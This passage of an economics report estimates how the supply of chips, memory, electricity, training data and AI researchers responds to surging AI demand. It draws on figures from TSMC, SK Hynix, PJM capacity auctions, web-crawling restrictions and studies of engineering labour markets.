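The 11% is Epoch AI's estimate of the four designers' share of all leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. The other two shares, just under 60% for 2026 and a projected 86% for 2027, cover only TSMC's 3 nm lines and come from SemiAnalysis, as reported by The Decoder. Because the 11% covers a broader market than the other two shares, the fall from 5 to 0.5 overstates how fast conditions changed.

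The elasticity can be roughly corrected by treating 3 nm and 5 nm wafers as one market. This broader market matters even to buyers who need only 3 nm chips, because TSMC is converting 5 nm machines to make them. Epoch AI estimates that 3 nm wafers made up about 41% of the combined output in late 2025. If AI took 60% of the 3 nm wafers and no 5 nm wafers, it would have about a quarter of the combined market, and the elasticity would be about 1.9. AI also uses many 5 nm wafers, so the true elasticity is lower.

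AI is already displacing demand from other industries. SemiAnalysis calls smartphones the "release valve" for the shortage, because expensive memory has reduced phone sales and freed wafers for AI. By its calculation, moving a quarter of the 3 nm wafers used for phones would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7. Those chips would still need HBM and packaging, so moving wafers from phones can ease the wafer shortage without increasing the number of finished AI chips by nearly as much.

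### Memory prices soared while TSMC rationed

Memory makers have mostly allocated their output by price. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reported that the contract price of a common 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Buyers who needed more memory than their contracts supplied paid another 30% to 50% on the spot market for immediate delivery. SK Hynix's operating profit reached 80% of its revenue in the third quarter, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. TSMC's operating profit was about 59% of its revenue.

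TSMC has raised prices far less. TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* cites a Nikkei Asia report that most increases for 2027 will be between 5% and 10%. Customers who order more than they forecast may pay a further 10% to 15%, which gives them a reason to forecast accurately. Wei told analysts that TSMC might like to raise prices four- or fivefold, but that its customers could not survive this and TSMC wanted them to trust it.

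The companies' products probably explain part of this difference. DRAM is largely standardised, so buyers can compare prices and switch suppliers. TSMC's customers spend years designing a chip around its process, and few would commit to a supplier that raised prices fivefold in a shortage.

TSMC instead decides how many wafers each customer gets. CNAS reports that TSMC turned down Nvidia's and Broadcom's requests for more capacity, and that it reserves some capacity for reliable customers such as Apple even when they pay less. This limits how much capacity AI companies can gain by outbidding phone makers. If TSMC protected half of the wafers that go to other buyers, the elasticity facing AI in the 60% row would fall from 0.5 to about 0.33.

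Rationing also makes TSMC's prices a poor guide to scarcity. Its sales are growing by 44% in a year when prices have barely changed. Dividing sales growth by the price change would greatly overstate how responsive supply is to price, because much of the output comes from capacity that TSMC planned earlier, and customers would buy much more at current prices. In November 2025 Wei put demand at roughly three times what TSMC could produce. Taken literally, with a supply elasticity of 0.1 and a demand elasticity of 1, this implies that prices would have to rise about 2.7-fold to balance the market. Duplicate orders and overambitious plans inflate the demand estimate, so the necessary price rise is smaller, but it is still likely to be well above 10%.

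When TSMC charges less than this, the companies that get wafers keep the difference or pass it on. The scarcity instead raises the price of finished chips or the rent for using them. A two-sided forecast should therefore use the rental price of compute as its price variable and treat TSMC's wafers as a quantity set by capacity and allocation.

#### What the memory boom implies for elasticities

Memory prices can be used to estimate how supply responds. According to 董, SK Hynix expects the DRAM demand that the industry can meet to grow by about 25% in 2027. Even if all that growth were a response to the 5.5-fold price rise, the supply elasticity would be only about 0.13 (log 1.25 / log 5.5). Memory makers would have expanded somewhat anyway, which lowers the estimate, but the switch to HBM raises it, because HBM uses wafers that would otherwise have produced more gigabytes. An elasticity of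 about 0.1 over a year or so looks reasonable.

The boom also gives a rough idea of how other buyers respond. CNAS cites forecasts that expensive memory would shrink the smartphone market by 13% in 2026 and the PC market by 11%. If phone makers paid five times as much for memory, a 13% fall in sales implies an elasticity of about 0.09. Many manufacturers will also put less memory in each device, and some have contracts at lower prices, so the true value is higher, perhaps 0.2, but still well below the 0.5 in the table.

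CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports a projection that data centres would use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. With this share, an *e* of 0.1 and an *n* of 0.2, the elasticity of memory supply to data centres is about 0.23. AI companies have already outbid phone and PC makers for enough memory to raise its price fivefold, and bidding more would gain them little.

### Shortage until 2030, or another glut

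Forecasts of when the shortage will end have moved later. In October 2025, SK Hynix expected HBM supply to stay tight through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily. A year later, it expected the wider memory shortage to last through 2030. Wei said in April 2026 that supply could meet demand in 2027, but by October TSMC expected 2027 to be worse than 2026. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory products, does not expect supply and demand to balance before the second half of 2028.

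These are all sellers, who benefit when customers expect a long shortage and sign contracts early. But they know their own construction schedules, and their forecasts have so far been too optimistic about supply.

The opposing view rests on the industry's history. Herbst cites Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who expects new memory factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 and warns that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also raises the risk of overcapacity. Much of the new capacity in the table of expansions opens within about 18 months, which fits this concern. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but was not sure whether there would be a dip before then.

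SK Hynix argues that long-term contracts have changed the memory cycle. It has signed agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years, that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices can move only within an agreed range. The company considers its DRAM and HBM effectively sold out until 2029, counting deals still under negotiation. In *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*, Hsiao (2026) agrees that the old cycle is giving way to steadier sales, but only "for now".

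Contracts protect the seller's revenue, but they can make spot prices more volatile. Suppose contracts cover half of all memory, and total demand falls by 20% while output stays the same. If contract customers still take everything they agreed to buy, demand in the other half of the market, the spot market, falls by 40%. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, the spot price would have to fall by 64% to clear that market, compared with 36% if there were no contracts. A collapse in spot prices could therefore exaggerate the fall in demand for AI, just as today's spot premium exaggerates what a large buyer with a contract pays for memory.

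## Measuring how electricity and data-centre supply responds

Electricity is harder to buy quickly than memory. A developer can outbid phone makers for memory chips that factories already produce, but a large new data centre usually needs a new power plant, a grid extension and heavy electrical equipment. Still, electricity is such a small part of the cost of computing that AI companies will pay several times the usual price to get it sooner.

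### How long each step takes

| Step | Current time |
|---|---|
| Connecting to the grid, from request to operation | 61 months (median) |
| Getting a gas turbine | 3–4 years |
| Getting the transformer that links a power plant to the grid | 3–4 years |
| Planning and building an efficient (combined-cycle) gas plant | 4–6 years |
| Getting an air permit for on-site generators | A year or more, even in the fastest states |
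| Building a data centre | 1–3 years |

The figure for the grid-connection wait comes from *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), SEC-API.io's review of disclosures by 42 companies. That figure appears to be for power plants, which wait in a different queue from data centres. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, from Works in Progress, gives a median wait of under 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

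The figures for turbines, transformers and gas plants come from *US Grid Constraints*, by SemiAnalysis researchers Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026). Turbines and transformers used to take about 18 months to get. The turbine maker GE Vernova is now mostly sold out through 2030, and its prices in the first half of 2026 were 20% higher than in late 2025.

Many of these steps overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't add up their durations. If a plant must wait five years for a grid connection and four for a turbine, and the waits start together, getting the turbine sooner won't let the plant open earlier. Many projects also fail. In PJM, the largest US electricity market, developers have abandoned about 24 gigawatts (GW) of power plants since 2020 after signing connection agreements. Permits caused 29% of recent schedule changes there, and supply chains caused 23%.

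### Why AI companies can pay more

Epoch AI estimates that a typical American AI data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, including the chips. The equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, cooling and other overheads add 14%, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The yearly electricity bill is therefore

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

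This is 7% of the total. The table applies the same costs to one chip that needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network (an illustrative figure):

| Price of electricity | Yearly electricity bill | Total yearly cost of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | $890 | $12,750 |
| Doubled | $1,770 | $13,640 (+7%) |
| Five times normal | $4,430 | $16,300 (+28%) |

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a higher estimate from the investment firm Bernstein, which put electricity at $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt, assuming 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Using that estimate in Epoch AI's model would raise electricity's share to 14%.

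By the rule for derived demand, AI companies' elasticity of demand for electricity equals electricity's share of the cost of compute (7%) times the elasticity of demand for compute (1). The result is only 0.07, compared with the 0.20 that OpenStax lists for electricity users in general. A 10% rise in the price of electricity would therefore cut AI companies' use of it by less than 1%.

Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* puts data centres' share of US electricity at about 5%, rising to 9% by 2030. With no new power plants and a demand elasticity of 0.2 among other users, the formula from the previous section gives data centres an effective supply elasticity of 3.8 at a 5% share and 2.0 at 9%. These figures overstate how easily AI companies can outbid other users, because regulated rates shield many households from wholesale prices and give them little reason to use less. A higher bid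 also doesn't connect a data centre to the grid any faster. AI companies have therefore looked for power elsewhere.

### Power from outside the usual queue

**On-site gas.** Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 GW of binding orders for generators at AI data centres, about 20 GW of them placed in the second quarter of 2026. They expect only about 3 GW of American computing capacity to run on such generators by the end of the year.

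A power plant for 1 GW of computing costs about $5 billion. If the owner pays it off at 13% a year, the rate Epoch AI uses for buildings, and its fuel costs as much as grid power would, the plant adds about $650 million a year. This raises the cost of compute by only 8%.

Holbrook and colleagues calculate that an AI company could earn back the plant's cost in 20 days, because selling AI through an API can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt. Average revenue per gigawatt is much lower. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $40 billion in August and it had 1.9 GW of capacity in 2025, which suggests at most about $20 billion per gigawatt. Even at that rate, earning back the plant's cost would take only about three months.

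When large turbines sold out, buyers turned to smaller engines and fuel cells. The number of manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centres rose from 12 to 22 in a year. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 gas engines, totalling over 2.1 GW, to supply 1.4 GW of computing. The extra capacity is for cooling and for the spare engines that an off-grid site needs. Permit and pipeline delays have already disrupted some projects, and owners of failed projects have begun reselling their turbines.

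Ontiveros and colleagues expect the US to add more than 20 GW of batteries a year. Most run for only two to four hours. Once a region has enough of them to cover short shortages, adding more four-hour batteries does little to improve reliability.

**Flexible use.** A data centre that shut down for 100 hours a year would lose about 1.1% of its computing. At $20 billion of revenue per gigawatt, that is worth about $230 million, roughly twice what PJM pays for a gigawatt of capacity for a year. An AI company would therefore rather pay for capacity than shut down, unless agreeing to shut down at times gets it connected sooner. PJM (2026) is developing "Connect and Manage" rules that offer this trade, and *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026) describes new rules for cutting power to data centres in a shortage.

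Orrerie's *The Power Bill* estimates that restarting a 0.835 GW reactor at Three Mile Island costs about $1.6 billion. This is much cheaper per gigawatt than on-site gas, but a restart takes two to four years and few closed reactors are suitable.

**Sites abroad.** The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the US in May 2025, and that Gulf states are offering developers energy and capital. Epoch AI has warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

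### High prices and little new capacity in PJM

PJM serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. In its capacity auctions, power plant owners promise that their plants will be available in a future year, and PJM tries to buy enough capacity to cover peak demand plus a reserve. Customers can also offer to cut their use at peak times. Prices are in dollars per megawatt (MW, a thousandth of a gigawatt) per day.

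| Delivery year | Price | Shortfall against target (MW) | New and upgraded capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | None | |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | None | |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | None | Nearly 2,700 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | 6,517 | 774 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | 6,831 | 525 |

Most of these figures come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The price rose elevenfold in four years, but the region's total installed capacity, before adjusting for reliability, began and ended that period at about 202,300 MW. It fell by about 6,500 MW in the first year and then recovered. Even if the price increase caused the whole 3.3% recovery, the supply elasticity was only about 0.013, compared with about 0.1 for memory.

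One reason is the timing of the auctions. PJM normally holds them more than three years before the delivery year, but it held the 2027/28 auction only about 18 months ahead and the 2028/29 auction about 23 months ahead. A new gas plant takes at least four years, so these auctions could mainly attract projects already under way, upgrades, and old plants that might otherwise have closed.

The price cap is another possible reason. PJM and the states' governors agreed on the cap to protect customers and on a price floor to protect investors. PJM simulated the 2028/29 auction without either limit and found that the price would have been 71% higher, at $554.72, while the quantity would have risen by only 77 MW. But the simulation reused the offers sellers made under the cap, so it can't show how many plants investors would have built or kept open if they had expected years of higher prices. PJM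 warns that a cap can reduce investment.

The cap hardly matters to an AI company. At $325 per megawatt per day, capacity costs about $119,000 per megawatt a year, or 1.4% of the cost of running a data centre. At $555, it would be 2.4%. Capacity prices affect other customers much more. Utility Dive quotes an estimate that a 10 MW industrial customer's monthly capacity charge will rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028.

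The price rise came partly from demand and partly from a change in how PJM rates plants' reliability for 2025/26, which reduced the capacity they could offer. In *Full of Cold Air* (2026), Boswall, Knuhtsen and Ontiveros argue that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres (Howland, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, 2026).

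The demand forecast may also be too high, because a developer can ask several utilities for power and build at only one site, much as chip buyers place duplicate orders. PJM plans a "backstop" purchase in March 2027, with contracts of up to 15 years, to fill the shortfall of about 6,800 MW. After utilities cut their forecasts for data centres and other large users, analysts at Jefferies said the purchase could be as small as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). In November, the market monitor and state advocates for electricity customers urged PJM to delay its next auction until it removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

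Forecasters should therefore use the PJM prices as evidence that supply responds slowly, but should not treat the reported shortfall as a measure of AI demand.

### When growth reduces supply

Rapid construction can provoke political opposition that makes sites harder to find. The Carnegie Endowment lists such opposition among the tightening limits on American data centres, along with grid capacity and permitting rules. Ontiveros and colleagues add that community pushback can delay new power plants. Rising electricity bills give residents one reason to object. Boswall and colleagues report that bills in PJM's region have risen by about 20%, though they mainly blame PJM's auction design and modelling.

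To include this in a forecast, suppose that whenever data-centre capacity grows by 1%, opposition removes sites worth *b*% of capacity. If *q* is growth in capacity and *p* the rise in price, both in logs, then

*q* = *e*·*p* − *b*·*q*

Solving for *q* gives an effective supply elasticity of *e*/(1 + *b*). If *e* is 1 and *b* is 0.5 (both illustrative), the effective elasticity is 0.67. With a demand elasticity of 1, a 10% rise in demand then adds 4% to capacity instead of 5%.

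The true value of *b* is probably lower for the whole country than for any one town, because developers can move. For example, xAI put its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and its power plant just across the border in Mississippi, where the rules were looser. Courts may also overturn some restrictions. A Heatmap headline listed by Faster, Please! refers to lawsuits challenging bans on new data centres as unconstitutional. But if many places adopt restrictions at once, moving will become harder and *b* will rise.

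### Will electricity limit AI, or just cost more?

Ontiveros and colleagues expect American data centres to add 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. The grid is gaining only about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, and other users need some of that. They expect the grid's spare capacity to run out by 2027. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* also describes a severe near-term supply crunch. In *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*, DiGangi (2026) describes a study for the Pennsylvania PUC, the state's utility regulator, that modelled what could happen if data centres keep growing. In the study's worst case, PJM would have too little power to meet demand on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times its planning standard.

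By contrast, Ho, Edelman and colleagues argued in a December 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. AI's growth so far supports them. Epoch AI estimated in a 2024 study that about 30 GW would be available for AI in the US in 2030. By the end of 2025, AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 GW. If three quarters of that was in the US, in line with Carnegie's count of clusters, the US already had about 22 GW of the 30 GW estimated for 2030.

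Some of that growth used up spare grid capacity, which can only be used once. PJM's reserve margin, the capacity it has beyond expected peak demand, fell from 20.4% for 2024/25 to 14.7% for 2028/29. On-site power is still too small to replace the grid, since the 3 GW expected by the end of 2026 is about a seventh of that year's planned additions. Electricity could therefore delay many projects in 2027 even though companies can afford it. Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generators to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028. If those generators arrive on time, electricity should then be mostly a matter of cost.

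A forecast could therefore treat grid power as nearly fixed for about four years and let on-site power, which makes compute perhaps 10% more expensive, grow after a delay of two or three years. More efficient chips also slow the growth in power demand. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware's energy efficiency improves by about 40% a year, so if additions of computing capacity keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the power needed for each year's new chips would grow only 1.8-fold a year.

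### How power shortages reduce chip orders

A company that expects to be short of power will buy fewer chips, and CNAS points out that chipmakers then have less reason to expand. CNAS also found that companies can face different limits at the same time. Microsoft was most concerned about energy in late 2025, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their main constraint had shifted from power to chips.

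The chip in the earlier example cost $40,000 and had to earn $11,200 a year to cover interest and its loss of value. If the buyer expects the chip to sit idle for a year waiting for power, the lost $11,200 raises its effective price by 28%. With a demand elasticity of 1, orders fall by 22%. The buyer could order later, but in a shortage it might lose its place in the queue.

Chipmakers can build too few factories if buyers expect a power shortage that never arrives. Suppose buyers expect enough power for 20 GW of new chips in 2028, and chipmakers build factories to match. If on-site generators raise the available power to 30 GW, developers can still run only 20 GW of new chips, and the rest of the power goes unused until more factories open. If power for only 15 GW arrives, a quarter of the chips sit in storage. A forecast that estimates chip and power limits separately and takes the lower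 one will miss this effect unless its estimate of chip supply depends on how much power buyers expected when chipmakers made their plans.

While chips are scarce, fewer data centres need power, which also gives utilities and generator makers time to catch up. Demand for electricity could jump when the new chip factories open in 2027 and 2028. Power shortages are already causing some delays, and the server maker Supermicro said in August 2026 that they were part of the reason its revenue had been lower than expected. TSMC checks on its customers' construction sites before it trusts their orders, so a late grid connection in Virginia can influence how many wafers it plans to make in Taiwan.

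## Measuring how data and research talent respond

A developer with enough chips and electricity still needs data to train on and researchers to decide how to use it. Neither is made in factories, so most of the response to a shortage comes from substitutes. Experts and AI systems can produce new data, and AI systems can do part of a researcher's job. The AI substitutes use compute, so their supply depends on the markets for chips and power.

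### When human-written text runs out

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known forecast of a data shortage in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). They estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens of text, based on the size of Google's index and the average length of a web page. They kept the best 10% to 40% of this text and assumed that developers could usefully train on it up to five times, which gave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

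Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and the largest training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, a single training run would need the whole stock after 3.75 years, in early 2028. The paper's fuller model, which also projects data needs from compute, gives a median date of 2028 and a range of 2026 to 2032.

In the forecast, the stock of text grows by 0% to 10% a year, regardless of what developers would pay for more. Villalobos and colleagues did consider paying people to write. Ten million people typing for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. At $300 billion, a million tokens would cost about $3,400. American businesses paid an average of $0.68 per million tokens for AI services in September 2026, so commissioning ordinary text makes little sense.

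The simple calculation shows which assumptions matter:

| Change to the forecast | Effect on the date when text runs out |
|---|---|
| Developers use 2.2 times as much text for the same compute | 11 months earlier |
| Websites withdraw 30% of the text | 5 months earlier |
| The stock grows 10% a year instead of not at all | 5 months later |
| The stock doubles | 9 months later |
| Algorithms need 37% less data each year | 4 years later |

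Demand grows so fast in this forecast that even doubling the supply of text delays the date it runs out by less than a year. Better algorithms matter more because their effect compounds. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given performance 2.5-fold a year, but nobody knows how much of this comes from using less data. The last row assumes that half of it does, measured in logs; if all of it did, the text would never run out.

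"Will we run out of data?" predicts that developers will get around the shortage of human-written text with synthetic data, other kinds of data and better algorithms. It does not predict that AI progress will stop in 2028.

### Websites that block AI crawlers

Demand can also reduce the supply of text. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined about 14,000 websites that supply text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections used for training. About 4,000 were the largest sources, and the rest were a random sample from the ten million sites that appear in all three collections. Using archived copies from 2016 to April 2024, the researchers tracked each site's terms of service and robots.txt file, which sets out which parts of the site crawlers (programs that copy web pages) may visit. They counted text as restricted if its site completely barred at least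 one of the AI developers or web archives in the study.

Restrictions rose sharply from mid-2023, after OpenAI and Google introduced separate crawler names for AI, which sites could block. Within a year, the restricted share of text from the largest sites rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. The share rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7% across the full collections, and from 3% to nearly 45% on large news sites.

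No single developer lost that much. The largest sites in C4 barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of their text, Anthropic's from 13.3%, Google's AI crawler from 9.8% and Meta's from 4.1%. They barred Google's search crawler from only 1%, presumably because search engines send them readers.

The law doesn't require crawlers to obey robots.txt, and a new restriction doesn't delete copies that developers already have. Even a 30% loss would bring the shortage forward by only five months, according to the calculation in the table. The restrictions have a larger effect on what kind of text remains. News, forums and social media drove the restrictions, so a crawler that respects them collects fewer recent texts and a larger share from shops and organisations' own sites. The restrictions also hurt new developers more than those who copied the web before 2023.

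Longpre and colleagues projected that another 7% to 11% of text from the largest sites would become restricted by April 2025. Publishers have since organised to charge for access. More than 40, including the *New York Times* and the *Economist*, joined a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). In November 2026 Anthropic made its first payment to a news publisher, the Associated Press, having previously argued that copyright law allowed it to train without paying (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*). *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported another multi-year agreement the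 same month.

A forecaster could treat this as a change in the shape of the supply curve, with less text available for free and more at a price, but the number of deals is a poor measure of the supply of training data because many deals have little to do with training. *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) reports that Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 deals by September, found that training rights were becoming less common in the contracts. Yahoo was the first to sign a collective licence that pays publishers according to how an AI product uses their work in its answers (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). An article that a chatbot looks up to answer a question is an input to serving users, not to training. *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (MediaPost,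 2026) describes an exception, in which Google is seeking permissions that would include training.

### Paying experts and building practice environments

Developers also pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write examples and judge models' answers. Mercor, which recruits these specialists, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% came from companies that develop AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June. In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

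This money buys little text compared with what is on the web. Mercor pays contractors about two thirds of its revenue, or roughly $410 million for the half-year. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that is 4.1 million hours of work. If the experts typed the whole time at 40 words a minute, they would produce about 12 billion tokens, or 0.003% of the effective stock of web text. Developers pay for knowledge and judgement that the web lacks, so a forecast should treat expert data as a separate input.

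The supply of experts looks fairly elastic so far. A company with scarce capacity can usually keep more of its revenue, as SK Hynix did during the memory shortage, when its operating profit reached 80% of revenue. Mercor's gross margin was only 33% in the second quarter. However, some of the scarcity may show up in experts' pay instead, and revenue figures don't separate higher prices from more hours. Demand is probably insensitive to price, because expert data costs developers little compared with compute. Mercor's annualised revenue from all its customers in June was about 4% of what OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026.

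Companies also build training environments, which are simulated software or workplaces where an AI agent attempts tasks and receives a score. Some researchers think these could replace human feedback for certain tasks. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs these environments, in July. Once an environment exists, an agent can practise in it thousands of times without more work from experts, but every attempt uses compute.

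Unlike chips, the same data can be sold to many buyers. If an environment costs $1 million to build, a single buyer has to cover the whole cost, but five buyers can pay $200,000 each. Extra demand can therefore lower the price of data, whereas companies bidding for the same chips drive the price up. A developer that wants an advantage over its rivals can pay to keep a dataset exclusive, which makes the data scarce again. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* describes Mercor's plans to find more customers among Chinese model developers.

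### Turning compute into data

AI systems can generate text on the scale of the web. OpenAI's models reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day in early 2024. That is 36.5 trillion a year, about half of what the ten million typists would produce. However, the volume of text is a poor measure of its value for training.

Early tests of how far developers can stretch or replace human text gave mixed results. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that repeating text and adding computer code could make up for having up to 75% less text. But when Shumailov and colleagues (2023) trained models repeatedly on other models' output, the output became more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces this problem. Synthetic data worked best where a program could check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, learned entirely from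 synthetic examples.

These experiments don't provide a single rate of substitution between synthetic and human tokens. A checked proof may be worth more than a page of web text, and an unchecked paraphrase may be worth almost nothing. So a forecaster should use a high rate for skills with checkable answers and a lower one for subjects such as law or history, where checking still takes an expert.

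The compute needed to generate data is easier to estimate. Training takes about 6 operations per token for each of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and generating a token takes about 2. Generating an entire training set with a model as large as the one being trained therefore adds a third to the compute for the run. If the developer keeps only one generated token in ten, generating the data takes 3.3 times as much compute as training on it.

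These ratios are the same for small and large runs, so the volume of synthetic data can grow as fast as compute. A chip shortage then causes a data shortage too. If compute makes up 80% of the cost of a synthetic dataset, a 50% rise in the price of compute makes the dataset 40% more expensive.

### Why a surge in demand first raises pay

When employers want more researchers than exist, at first they can only bid for the same people. Some retired or former researchers return and others move in from neighbouring fields, but training new ones takes years. Kuehn and Salzman add that companies can't easily find substitutes for engineering skills, which drives pay up further in the short run.

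Most R&D spending goes on salaries. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American survey data to show that higher government R&D spending significantly raised scientists' and engineers' pay, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the study, reports no such increase for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore less likely to explain the result.

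Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how much research government spending produces may be 30% to 50% too high, because the spending also raises researchers' pay. Companies that received no subsidy also had to pay their researchers more, which discouraged some of their own research.

Later evidence is more favourable to spending. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied industries in developed countries and companies in France, using changes in defence budgets to isolate the effect of public money. According to ITIF (2019), a technology think tank, they found that 10% more government-funded R&D led to 4.3% more private R&D. The National Interest's *Note to Trump* quotes their finding that the private increase came from more research jobs and not only from higher pay. The earlier and later studies measured different things, and both could be right if money raises pay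 first and employment later. They suggest that someone forecasting AI progress shouldn't assume a larger salary budget will bring proportionally more researchers.

### Freeman's cycle of engineering graduates

The cobweb model from the section on adjustment costs also applies to people. *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (Freeman, 1976) used it to explain why American engineering swung between shortages and gluts. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) illustrates the cycle with the creation of NASA in 1958. Demand for engineers jumps and their pay rises, so more students choose engineering, but they take about four years to graduate. When they all enter the market, pay drops, enrolment falls, and four years later employers face another shortage.

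Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, sets out Freeman's two main equations:

first-year enrolment = *α*₁·(engineers' starting pay) − *α*₂·(pay in other professions) + *α*₃·(last year's enrolment)

engineers' starting pay = −*β*₁·(new graduates) + *β*₂·(R&D spending) + *β*₃·(output of durable goods)

The delay arises because the number of new graduates depends on enrolment four years earlier. An earlier version of the model explained about 90% of the variation in enrolment and pay from 1948 to 1967. This fit is limited evidence for the model, because series that trend together often fit well even if neither causes the other. But when Syverson extended the analysis to 1986, the model still followed the large swings in enrolment, including a slump in the early 1970s and a peak in 1982. The number of college-age people had no significant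 effect.

Students may anticipate demand better than Freeman assumed. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, also found that enrolment responds strongly to career prospects, but a model in which students partly anticipate future demand fitted their data as well. If students expect a boom to end, fewer of them enrol during it and the cycle is milder. Immigration also shortens the cycle, because a foreign engineer can fill a job within about a year if visas are available.

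AI research often requires a doctorate, which adds years to the delay, and university funding can also limit how many people get one. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) found that enrolment in biomedical doctorates responded to the job market but followed the number of government-funded places especially closely. High salaries at AI companies won't produce many more doctorates if universities can't fund the students. Those salaries could even reduce the number if they draw faculty away from teaching.

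Temporary funding also causes problems. The US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, then slowed the budget's growth. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* concludes that this change of pace created substantial adjustment problems in the market for researchers. An AI boom that ended in 2029 could cause similar problems for students who start a doctorate today.

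### Pay and migration in the AI boom

In China, an ordinary AI researcher's baseline pay rose from about 1 million yuan a year to 2 million ($280,000) between 2025 and 2026, according to people quoted in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. Doctoral interns in the most sought-after teams can earn 5,000 yuan or more a day, whereas two years earlier they averaged 10,000 yuan a month. Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) reports that Israeli researchers earn up to 90,000 shekels a month plus stock options.

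These figures come from recruiters and employees, who may remember the best offers most clearly. Reports also differ on the highest pay. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts the highest Chinese packages at 20 million yuan a year, while 华尔街见闻 describes a handful above 100 million. To calculate a supply elasticity from the pay rise, a forecaster also needs to know how much the number of qualified researchers grew. If it grew by 15% while pay doubled, the elasticity would be about 0.2, similar to the short-run values for chips.

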